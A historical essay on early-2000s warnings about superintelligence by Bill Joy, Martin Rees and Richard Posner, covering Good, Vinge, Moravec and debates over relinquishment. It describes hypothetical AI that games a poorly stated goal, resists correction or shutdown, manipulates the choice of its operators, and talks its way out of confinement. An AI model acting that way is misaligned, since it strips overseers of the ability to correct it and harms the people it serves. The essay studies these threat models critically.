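# Superintelligence in the catastrophe writing of Bill Joy, Martin Rees and Richard Posner, 2000 to 2004

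## The three works and the idea of runaway AI before 2000

A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Between 2000 and 2004, three well-known authors warned general readers that such machines might bring catastrophe. None of the three worked on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The computer scientist Bill Joy wrote a magazine essay, and the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner each wrote a book that also covered many other dangers. They usually wrote of "intelligent" or "superintelligent" robots. Such warnings reflect a fear of runaway AI, meaning AI that improves, copies or spreads itself until people can no longer stop or correct it.

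### The authors and their readers

Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a Californian computer maker. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s he had worked on what became the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and at Sun he helped to design microprocessors and worked on the technology around the Java language. He had also co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology, so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider to computing. Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) was a long article in the April issue of *Wired*, a monthly magazine for people who worked in technology or followed it closely. Karin (2000), who directed a partnership of American supercomputing centres, reported that July that the article was "getting a lot of buzz". By then Joy had raised the same worries at meetings sponsored by the Aspen Institute and on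 CNN.

Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, with the title *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He was then a cosmologist at Cambridge and Britain's Astronomer Royal, an honorary post, and later became president of the Royal Society, the British academy of sciences. He had already written several popular books on the universe, and this one was also for general readers. The philosopher Bostrom (2009) could still count only three serious recent books on threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, including Rees's.

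Posner sat on the federal court of appeals in Chicago and taught at the University of Chicago Law School. He had made his name applying economics to law, on subjects far from robotics. Oxford University Press published his *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004 for general readers interested in law and public policy.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of runaway AI is older than all three works. The historical timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* recounts that the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over people, and called for every machine to be destroyed. The modern version of the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good.

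*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine was the last invention people would ever need to make.

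Good's conclusion held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations omit this condition, including the one in the web entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, which stops just before it. The condition is important because Good expected the machine itself to supply the method of control, and a machine will supply an honest method only if it is already cooperative. The intelligence explosion does nothing to produce that docility, so the machine must have it beforehand.

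In a 1959 paper that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, Good wrote that machines might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he was explaining why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then later replace them with robots. He advised keeping an eye on the machine's "motivation", as one should with politicians.

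### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, put a date on the idea and expected a much worse outcome. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) said he expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought computers or large networks might "wake up", or people might become superhuman through close links with computers or through biology. Once such minds drove progress, they would create still more intelligent minds on a shorter timescale, and human models of the future would stop working, a point Vinge called the Singularity.

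Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that he had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He then considered the obvious safeguards and rejected each.

Vinge argued that laws would fail because all advances in automation bring a military or economic advantage, and banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Confinement would fail because the machine would think much faster than its keepers. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who thought a million times more slowly. (At that ratio, one minute for the keepers is almost two years for the prisoner.) Over years of its own time, the prisoner could surely devise some "helpful advice" that led to its release. Rules built into the machine's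 mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, would also fail because of competition. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and people would prefer the rivals.

The weakest part of Vinge's argument is the step from competition to inevitability. He offered no case in which states had tried to hold back a dangerous technology and failed, and he assumed that every restriction would sacrifice more ability than it was worth. He was more careful about whether the Singularity would come at all. He wrote that if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and the growth of computing power would level off early in the new century. He also thought people had some influence, since they could still set the "initial conditions". In *Technological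 Singularity* (1993), the version for the *Whole Earth Review*, he added that a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than one descended from creatures of "fang and talon", but he had no method for making it so.

### The forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil

By the end of the 1990s two books had turned a speculation into something like a timetable. Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, predicted machines of human intelligence by 2040 and machines beyond it by 2050. He welcomed the prospect and called such machines "children of our minds". (Joy would take a darker argument from the same book, about robots competing with people for resources.)

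The date rests on a calculation that Moravec set out in full in *Rise of the Robots*, an article of December 1999. The processing layer of the human retina detects edges or movement in about a million small regions of the image, some ten times a second in each, or 10 million times a second in all. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that each detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions. The retina therefore does the work of a computer running at 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, so in round numbers a computer would need 100 million MIPS to match it.

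A typical personal computer of 1999 fell short of the human brain by a factor of about a million, and Moravec estimated that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years. A factor of a million is twenty doublings, so his estimate implies one doubling every eighteen months to two years. At the rate he reported for the 1990s, one doubling a year, it would take twenty years. That may be why Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, had predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware as early as the 2020s. Before then, he expected robots with the minds of lizards by 2010, then mice, then monkeys.

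All this assumes that the retina is a fair sample of the brain and that the software will arrive once the hardware does. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) cited chess as support. The computer Deep Blue had reached world-champion strength with about one-thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his own brainpower to the game. His figure for Kasparov is a guess, so the comparison is weak evidence. Moravec did say he would be proved wrong if robots with computing power to spare still lacked some human or animal skill.

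Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, reached an earlier date by a similar route. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in January 1999, he projected the exponential growth of computing into the new century. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review from that spring, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by 2020 to 2025. His publisher traces his prediction of human-level machine intelligence by 2029 to this book and its 2005 successor. He predicted that people would then merge with their machines and come close to immortality. The reviewer in Kirkus Reviews' *The Age of Spiritual Machines* noted that the projection needed "a certain faith in as yet unforeseeable technical breakthroughs". Others made similar projections, and Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for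 expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

The hardware trends behind these forecasts can suggest when a human-level machine might appear, and Good's argument concerns what happens next. Neither gives any reason to expect the machine to be docile. Moravec simply assumed that people would keep writing the laws under which fully automated companies operated.

### Four ways to respond

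Anyone who took the prospect seriously had roughly four courses open.

- **Pre-emptive design** means making a machine's goals safe before it becomes powerful, because people may be unable to correct them afterwards. From 2001 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for a benevolent machine built in this way.
- **Relinquishment** is Joy's word for choosing not to develop certain technologies or pursue certain knowledge.
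- **Ordinary regulation** consists of rules, licences, reviews and liability of the kind that governments apply to drugs, reactors and aircraft, and correct as experience accumulates.
- **Precaution** means restricting an activity before anyone has proved it harmful, because the possible harm is grave.

They differ most clearly when a fault is discovered late. Suppose a health ministry commissions a machine to keep hospital waiting lists short. For three years the lists shrink because the machine schedules operations better than the staff did. In the fourth year the ministry lets it rewrite its own software and gives it control of budgets and recruitment. In the sixth year an auditor discovers that the machine has been shortening the lists partly by making it hard for patients to join them. The ministry wanted patients treated but had asked for short lists, and these goals had much the same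 result while the machine could do little except schedule operations.

Correcting the machine would now make the lists longer, so a machine that pursues short lists has a reason to prevent the correction, even without malice or fear of death. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro put forward the general argument that a system will usually achieve less of its goal, whatever that goal is, if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, as described in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field. This machine also controls recruitment, which is where Good's story about the hand-picked operators began. The example assumes that the machine is capable of preventing correction; whether a real machine ever would be is a separate question.

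An ordinary regulator would have licensed the machine in the first year on the basis of trials and inspected it regularly after that. In the sixth year the regulator would order the hospitals to withdraw it and would write a stricter rule for the next one. Aviation authorities respond to crashes in much the same way. This method works only if people can still act on what they learn from the first serious failure, and here the order comes two years after the machine gained the means to resist it. An inspector could have caught the fault in time, but only by detecting the wrong goal despite three years of good results. Liability has a further problem, which Joy took from David Forrest's work on nanotechnology: no developer could ever pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so the threat of damages cannot be set at the right level.

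The fourth year is the last point at which precaution would be useful. The regulator would forbid the ministry to let the machine rewrite itself or run budgets until someone had shown that this was safe. With no evidence of harm yet, the regulator would need to know in advance which new power was dangerous, and would have to resist pressure from a ministry that could point to three years of shorter queues.

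Pre-emptive design comes before the first year. The designers would have to state the goal correctly, which means finding everything that "short lists" left out, or build a machine that accepts correction even when its goal is wrong. The second is harder than it sounds. Burden describes a later result by Nate Soares and colleagues about a machine with a shutdown button. The machine will resist being shut down if it values shutdown too little, and will try to make people press the button if it values shutdown too much. If the designers balance the values so that it is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The designers would need to solve such problems before they had a powerful machine to test the solutions on.

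Relinquishment comes earliest, stopping the research before anyone learns how to build a machine that can rewrite itself and outplan the people who run it. The ministry would continue with human schedulers and longer queues. So would every other ministry, and companies and armies would have to give up their own uses of the same research. Rivals would need to agree to this and have some way to check that everyone complies, so Vinge's objection about competition applies fully here.

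In practice the four overlap. A law can require pre-emptive design, for example, and a ban on a line of research may be either precaution or relinquishment. Good evidence of safety would end a precautionary ban, but someone who has relinquished a technology is no longer looking for that evidence.

Which course fits depends on what an author believes about the machine. Four questions help identify what Joy, Rees and Posner believe: what makes the machine dangerous, whether people could correct a mistake afterwards, who should act, and by what means. The danger might come from a badly chosen goal, but it might equally come from self-copying, economic competition or the people who own the machine, and better goals would do little about the owners. The time available depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Regulators can learn from a mistake that people can repair, but if repair is impossible,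 someone has to act before the machine is powerful, and it matters a great deal whether that is an engineer, one government or all governments together.

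## Bill Joy's essay of 2000: how robots could displace humans

Joy had heard talk of conscious robots before and had taken it for science fiction. He began to take it seriously in the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar at a technology conference, when Kurzweil joined him and the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil said people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy respected Kurzweil and was struck that he thought intelligent robots were close. He left with a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made him more uneasy.

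The resulting essay describes at least four ways people could lose out to machines: dependence, competition, self-replication and uploading. Joy does not number them or say which he thinks most likely, and two are other people's arguments, which he quotes at length.

Robots are also a smaller part of the essay than its title suggests. The essay is about 11,000 words long, though Markoff (2000), who reported on it for *The New York Times*, put it at 20,000. By a rough count, robots and AI take up between a fifth and a quarter of the essay, mostly near the beginning, and about 700 words of that discussion are quotation. Joy's main subject is genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) together. When he goes through them in turn, he gives robotics about 280 words, genetic engineering 460 and nanotechnology 860. He offers no estimate of the danger himself but passes on two, both for the overall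 danger rather than for robots alone. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil thought humanity had a better than even chance of coming through.

### Dependence on machines

A passage quoted in Kurzweil's book troubled Joy most. The reader learns only on the next page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in this passage's reasoning.

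Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. People must then either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them.

In the first case, people hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions turn out better, but they never surrender power and the machines never seize it. Meanwhile, society grows so complicated that no human could make the decisions that keep it running. By then the machines are in effective control, and turning them off "would amount to suicide".

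The hospital machine in the earlier example had a reason to resist correction. In Kaczynski's scenario the off switch works, but people depend on the machines too much to use it. A regulator would struggle to say when the danger began, since each handover was an improvement when it happened. But this dependence is a disaster only if, as Kaczynski says in passing, no one can guess how such machines will behave. If people had good grounds to expect the machines to go on serving them, they would have lost some independence and perhaps not much else. Pre-emptive design is an attempt to provide those grounds, but Kaczynski assumes that nobody can provide them.

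In the second case the machines obey, and a tiny elite controls the large ones. The elite no longer needs anyone else's labour, so the rest of humanity is a burden to it. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would keep people healthy, supply them with hobbies and treat anyone dissatisfied, and people would end up like domestic animals. Machines that are "safe" only in the sense that they do what their owners ask would not prevent any of these outcomes.

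Joy reads the whole passage as a warning about unintended consequences, and compares it with the overuse of antibiotics, which bred resistant bacteria. That reading suits the first case, but not the case of an elite that exterminates people intentionally, to which Joy does not return. In an interview that April, Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he even leaned towards accepting some concentration of control. He thought it difficult but conceivable to manage a world in which many companies had disastrous technologies in their laboratories, but unacceptable for every person in the world to have them.

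His quotation also stops at a convenient point. In the full manifesto, as The Washington Post (1995) printed it, the next paragraph supposes that the computer scientists fail. The result is nearly as bad, with a growing surplus of less able workers and ever more training and conformity for the rest. Kaczynski concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system". For him AI was one case in an argument against industrial society, and the argument did not need it. (He later returned Joy's attention. In The Anarchist Library's *Forward to Technological Slavery* he cites Joy, Rees and Posner together, as people frightened by technology whom nobody could call radical.)

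### Competition with robot industries

Joy took his next argument from Moravec's *Robot*. Ten million years ago, the sea separated North and South America, and marsupials lived in the south. After the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals from the north, which had slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving their prices beyond what people could pay.

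Robots could displace humans through competition without being hostile to them or even noticing them. This was also the version that reached newspaper readers, since Markoff described the robot danger as superintelligent machines competing with their creators for resources.

Unlike the marsupials, people have property and votes as well as their ability to compete, so the analogy is imperfect. Moravec recognized this. In the lines Joy quotes, he adds that governments could tax the robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. His 1993 essay *The Age of Robots* had already explained how this might work. Shareholders would still receive dividends when no one had a job. The state could give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries, or gradually lower the pension age to birth. People's survival would then depend on whether they could keep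 taxing companies much cleverer than they are.

Moravec's answer was to make the companies willing to pay. Joy mentions this only in a clause about laws decreeing that robot industries be "nice". *The Age of Robots* puts the laws in the companies' software. Powerful reasoning modules would plan a company's actions, and much simpler modules would score the possible outcomes as good or bad. The scoring would follow an elaborate version of the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, with human rights and anti-trust provisions added. A company built like this would have no desire to cheat, but it might still find creative readings of its laws, so Moravec allowed for a period of tuning. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any that went wrong.

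This is pre-emptive design in outline. Its obvious weakness is that tuning corrects a machine after it has begun to misread its laws, so the machine must already accept correction. In a 1995 interview for *Wired*, kept on record by Elon University, Charles Platt suggested to Moravec that a second set of rules, added to catch breaches of the first, left the system unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he said that crafting these machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He also expected the laws to stop constraining companies that moved into space and rebuilt themselves without direction from voters.

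Joy discusses none of this, although the 1999 book did cover the subject. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, on Moravec's own site, advertises the book's "arrangements for a comfortable human existence in a fully automated economy".

Joy did reply to the Darwinian part. When the two men debated at Stanford on April 1, 2000, Moravec argued that machines that wiped out humanity would still be a higher form of evolution. Joy told Salon that human evolution had long been cultural. He said societies choose to have a safety net although business would be more efficient without one, and they could make such choices about robots too. This is a good reply, and it also makes Moravec's marsupial analogy less frightening, because the analogy assumes a completely free market, which governments can choose not to have.

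### Self-replication

Joy considered self-replication the danger common to all of GNR. The Register (2000), a British technology news site, took this to be his main concern, and the essay supports that reading. He wrote that a bomb goes off once, but "one bot can become many". Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where a program that copies itself can at worst disable machines or bring down a network. He thought the same process could do far more harm in the physical world. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published the same year in the magazine *Wild Duck Review*, he told Walker that a self-replicating robot would be almost like a wild species, such as a rabbit.

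Joy thought that some mistakes would be impossible to correct, but his reason differed from Good's. Good imagined a machine that outwitted the people who might switch it off, whereas Joy's replicator could be no smarter than a virus and still spread too far for anyone to recall it.

That is why Joy can treat three very different technologies as one problem, though robots fit the pattern worst. His example for genetics is the engineered plague in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. For nanotechnology it is "gray goo", the nickname for a scenario described by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which tiny replicators escape and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. For robots it is the Borg, the half-mechanical hive in *Star Trek*. Joy says that GNR weapons will need no large facilities or rare raw materials and that knowledge alone will be enough. This is plausible for a virus, which uses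 its host's cells to reproduce, but a robot needs motors, metals, batteries and computer chips, and someone has to run the factories that make them.

He also wavered about who would release the replicators. He told Salon that commercial companies did not worry him but "crazy people" did. He told Walker that he was less concerned about some James Bond megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. The difference matters for the remedy, because a business would probably use a reliable method of making robots safe, if one existed, but someone who wants to do harm would leave it out.

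### Uploading

In Joy's last route, people might willingly and gradually replace themselves with machines, "downloading" their minds into hardware and becoming nearly immortal. Joy asked Danny Hillis, a supercomputer builder whose judgment he trusted more than anyone's, about this prospect. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

Joy was not reassured. He thought a robotic existence would probably be unlike a human one in any sense that people now understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children", which contradicts Moravec's favourite phrase. He offered no argument for this in the essay. He came closer to one when he told Walker that silicon life would go on evolving, so "it won't be human for long". That may well be true of distant descendants, but it does not show that the first person to upload would have lost anything, and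 Hillis was talking about people like himself.

Nobody in this story is overpowered, and it is hard to call it runaway AI. Joy does quote Moravec's warning that a human could become seriously dangerous "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot". In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec explains that the inbuilt laws would bind companies but not a person who became a machine. He therefore proposed that anyone who wanted to become one should give up legal standing as a human being and leave the Earth, with a severance payment. Careful design of artificial minds would not remove this danger, because such a machine would have started out as a person.

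### The "small step" to a robot species

Until 1999 Joy expected Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, to reach physical limits around 2010. That summer the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which individual molecules replace transistors, was now practical. Joy concluded that progress could continue at the same rate for another thirty years. By 2030, he thought, industry could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". He thought an intelligent robot possible by then too.

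Joy had been more cautious a few months earlier. In a short talk in October 1999, later printed as Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, he gave the same hardware forecast, dated 2029, but said only that people might create artificial intelligences exceeding their own "within the next century". The essay reports no advance in AI software that would explain its earlier date. Joy seems to have used computing power as a proxy for intelligence, although he also writes that in all his years of designing software and processors he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

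Moravec himself had a slower timetable, and expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. In organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he tells the Stanford audience, with Joy on the same panel, that research robots could run down hallways for about a day before they got lost or stuck. He reckoned that the computers that had just made three-dimensional vision possible for robots were about equal to a guppy.

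Joy says that once an intelligent robot exists, it is "only a small step to a robot species", meaning robots that can make evolved copies of themselves. Most of his case for robots as a danger in their own right depends on this one sentence.

A robot as clever as a human engineer could not design its successor alone, because no human engineer can design a robot alone. But each extra copy of its software would cost little more than the computer it runs on, and a thousand copies would make a large research department. This is a reasonable argument for the small step, but Joy does not make it, and he does not use the idea of an intelligence explosion either. He mentions neither Good nor Vinge, and the word "superintelligent" occurs in the essay only in the phrase from Moravec.

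The copies would also need bodies, and Joy may have been relying on nanotechnology to make them. He thought a breakthrough in assemblers, machines that build things at the molecular level, was quite likely within twenty years, and he repeated the claim that they could make any product for no more than the cost of wood. Assemblers would let a robot reproduce almost anywhere, instead of depending on mines, power stations and chip plants, which people own and can close. Moravec's route avoids this problem because robots already run the factories in his future, but reaching that point takes decades of economic change, which is not a small step.

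The hardest gap to fill in Joy's argument is motive. A virus copies itself because of how it is built, but an intelligent robot might be built to do anything, and Joy gives no reason why it would make more robots. One possible reason is that its owner tells it to. In *The Age of Robots*, owners can give advanced robots general orders such as "earn a living" or "make more robots". Another possible reason follows from Omohundro's point about off switches, which a later article in Scientific American illustrates with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. If someone switched that robot off, a spare copy could still fetch the coffee. This doesn't explain why a robot would copy itself without limit, though a more ambitious goal might.

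None of this rules out a robot species. The step to one is small if somebody has given robots a goal that more robots would serve, and if either assemblers exist or robots run industry. Joy states the condition about assemblers elsewhere in the essay, and he quotes an author who describes robots running industry. He does not address the robots' goal, which depends on how people design them.

### Unreliable software and built-in rules

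Joy had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and it seemed to him more than likely that the robotic future would turn out worse than its admirers imagined. "My personal experience suggests we tend to overestimate our design abilities," he wrote. He thought his grandmother, a nurse who distrusted the overuse of antibiotics, would have found it arrogant to design a "replacement species" when people have so much trouble making simple things work.

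On its own, the remark could also count against Joy's fear, since engineers who cannot get simple programs to work may not manage an intelligent robot by 2030 either. It supports his fear only if it is easier to make a machine powerful than to make it safe. Joy came close to saying so in Salon, where he argued that attack requires overwhelming force while defence requires reliability. A burglar can walk down the street until he finds a house with a broken alarm, but each householder needs an alarm that works. One could say much the same of a powerful machine, which can tolerate many faults in its abilities but may cause disaster through a single fault in its goals. However, Joy was talking about weapons and his own work on dependable systems, and did not extend the point to goals.

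Joy mentions rules built into robots three times in the essay, including a brief memory of discovering Asimov's *I, Robot*, with its Three Laws of Robotics, as a schoolboy. He writes the laws out in a footnote to Moravec's word "nice". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Joy calls these the most famous view of ethical rules for robots, but he neither proposes nor refutes them. Roger Clarke, in an analysis of the laws, writes only that they "appear" to secure human dominion over robots, and then turns to Asimov's own stories to see how they work in practice.

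The third mention is a sentence about robots like the Borg, which replicate or mutate until they escape the ethical constraints their creators gave them. Joy's evidence is that science fiction is full of such stories. He could have made an argument close to Vinge's point about competition. If robots are copied inexactly, some copies will lose a rule they were meant to obey. If obeying that rule takes time or materials, those copies will multiply faster than the rest, and after enough generations hardly any robot will still have the rule.

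But this requires copying errors, and a computer can check copies against the original and discard any that differ. A robot clever enough to design its successors also has a reason to preserve its goals in them, because successors with other goals would do less to achieve its own. Mutation is therefore a serious worry with crude replicators, the kind Joy feared from biology and nanotechnology, but a weaker one with the intelligent robots to which he applied it.

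An argument against pre-emptive design would have to show either that people cannot get a machine's goals right in advance or that the right goals would not last. Joy begins both arguments when he discusses unreliable software and mutating robots, but he never develops them or directs them at anyone's proposal. His list of what humanity might do does not include giving machines safe goals. He considers leaving the Earth and building defensive shields, rejects both, and names relinquishment as the only realistic alternative.

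Joy told Salon that he did not think there were technical fixes to many of these problems, but he gave no argument for that view. He may have come closest to the subject at Stanford. In The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an unnamed audience member paraphrases him as worried that machines would have vast processing power and no base of values to guide it. If the paraphrase is accurate, Joy had noticed the problem that pre-emptive design is meant to solve.

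In fairness to Joy, nobody in 2000 had a method for building robots with safe goals. Good had hoped for a docile machine without saying how to build one, and Moravec admitted that his own scheme was unstable. Joy could have made a strong case that safe design was beyond human ability, and his experience would have given it weight. He made that kind of case against Drexler's shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, which he said might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect, but he didn't make one against building robots with safe goals.

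## Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research, and the replies to it

Joy proposes relinquishment late in the essay, after rejecting two other ways of surviving GNR. He calls it "the only realistic alternative."

### Escape and shields

Some people had already proposed leaving the Earth as soon as possible and colonising the galaxy with probes that copy themselves at each star. Joy noted that if Kurzweil and Moravec were right, the move might be necessary by the middle of the 21st century. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be nearly everyone, and he suspected that those who left would take their problems with them. Both objections are fair, but he missed the simpler one that the plan depends on self-replicating robots, which are among the dangers people would be trying to escape.

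Joy began his case against shields with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who knew of the discussions, thought that a local defence might let through only a few per cent of missiles but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. He guessed that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles. Joy found a similar fault in Drexler's shield against runaway nanotechnology, and then, in two sentences, made the same objection to shields against robotics and genetic engineering. He wrote that nobody could build such shields in time and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

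Joy gave Walker the more general reason that defence has to be perfect, so an immune system would have to stop every virus, including unknown ones. This is true of nuclear missiles, since each one that gets through can destroy a city, but it is less true of things that replicate. Suppose each copy of a replicator makes three more, and a defence destroys three in every four copies before they reproduce. Every four copies then leave only three successors, so each generation is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. Vaccination can stop an epidemic this way without reaching everybody. A weaker form of Joy's point still holds, because the defenders need some defence against each new kind of replicator, and they need it early.

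Intelligent robots are harder to shield against, since they could study the defence and find a way round it. The defenders would presumably need machines at least as clever. Joy would be right to call those machines as dangerous as the attackers, unless their builders had good reason to trust them. Pre-emptive design is an attempt to find out whether builders could ever have such a reason, but Joy left it off his list. His rejection of shields against robots therefore assumes that pre-emptive design would fail.

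Joy also says little about ordinary regulation. In a footnote, he says that Forrest's argument about liability leaves only government regulation to protect people, "not a comforting thought". He doesn't explain why, and relinquishment would itself need a great deal of government regulation.

### Treaties, inspections and an oath

Joy's model was the United States' decision, made alone and without preconditions, to stop developing biological weapons. By his account, these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so the country that created them would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and a convention on chemical weapons in 1993. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons, or cutting them to 100 worldwide, would help build a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

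Joy's own history of the bomb is less encouraging. In 1946 the United Nations received a plan to put nuclear weapons work under an international agency but never adopted it, and in 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb. Joy thought the problem had been simpler then because military and civilian uses were fairly easy to separate, tests and radioactivity were easy to detect, and the work could stay in national laboratories.

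Joy wrote that the harder it was to tell forbidden research from legitimate research, the harder it would be to check that nobody was doing it. By that rule, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) are close to the worst case, because companies were developing them for sale. Inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer networks. Joy expected strong resistance over privacy and trade secrets, and thought companies might accept openness in exchange for new forms of intellectual property. He suggested one form to Salon, a secret patent that would let a company own its work on a virus without publishing it. He immediately doubted that anyone could enforce a largely secret patent, and said the idea sounded like Kafka.

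The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a poor model for such inspections. Joy wanted a similar system "on an unprecedented scale", but the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. Joy had predicted the kind of resistance that came in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, partly to protect companies' trade secrets.

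The treaty also bans work according to its purpose, so a company may grow dangerous bacteria to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Several of the dangers Joy saw in robots involve no hostile purpose, such as people coming to depend on machines that work well, or robot industries outbidding people for land and energy. A ban on robot weapons would not prevent these dangers. Inspectors would need a rule against building machines above some level of ability, and Joy never proposed one.

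Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to help with enforcement by adopting a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and reporting colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered for it. When he repeated the idea at a conference in Maine that autumn, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* pointed out that a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already proposed an oath for scientists, engineers and executives. The "crazy people" Joy feared would not keep an oath, but colleagues who kept it might notice what those people were doing.

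The philosopher Max More thought Joy's proposal was unenforceable. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He saw no way to prevent every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that billions of people needed. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and wrote that coercion would make it a "frightening dystopia".

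Joy could have answered that the failure was only partial. A handful of states have nuclear weapons but no private person does, and he had told Salon that he could not accept everyone having such power. On that view, partial control would be well worth having. But Joy also believed that a single release could never be recalled, which would make partial control much less valuable.

### Doing the right thing "only at last"

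Joy thought there was little time to arrange any of this. He quoted Churchill's remark that Americans always do the right thing after examining every alternative, but warned that with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, doing it "only at last" might mean losing the chance. He pointed out that anyone can copy an idea, while uranium must be mined and refined. He also expected little warning, because the breakthrough to self-replication might come as suddenly as the first cloned mammal, whereas the last step to the atomic bomb had been large and hard.

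Advocates of pre-emptive design also argue that people may have only one chance, but for a different reason. The hospital machine prevented its own correction because correction would frustrate its goal. In Joy's argument, people lose their chance because knowledge has spread too far for any law to control, whatever the machine's goal is. The same would be true of a recipe for a plague. His argument is about when governments have to act, and he could have made it without mentioning intelligent machines.

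Which remedy makes sense depends on the main danger. If it is the spread of knowledge, a method of building safe robots helps only so far, because someone may build an unsafe one anyway. If it is a machine that resists correction, a ban only postpones the problem unless it lasts forever or somebody uses the time to learn how to build a safe machine. Under Joy's scheme, that work might well be among the research that people gave up.

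### Brown and Duguid on how society slows technology

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied that April in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. Brown and Duguid (2000) compared Joy to the forecasters of the 1950s who expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Those forecasters had looked only at the technology and overlooked the protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties that together slowed nuclear power "to a crawl". Brown and Duguid argued that Joy, too, saw a powerful technology coming but overlooked the forces that could slow it.

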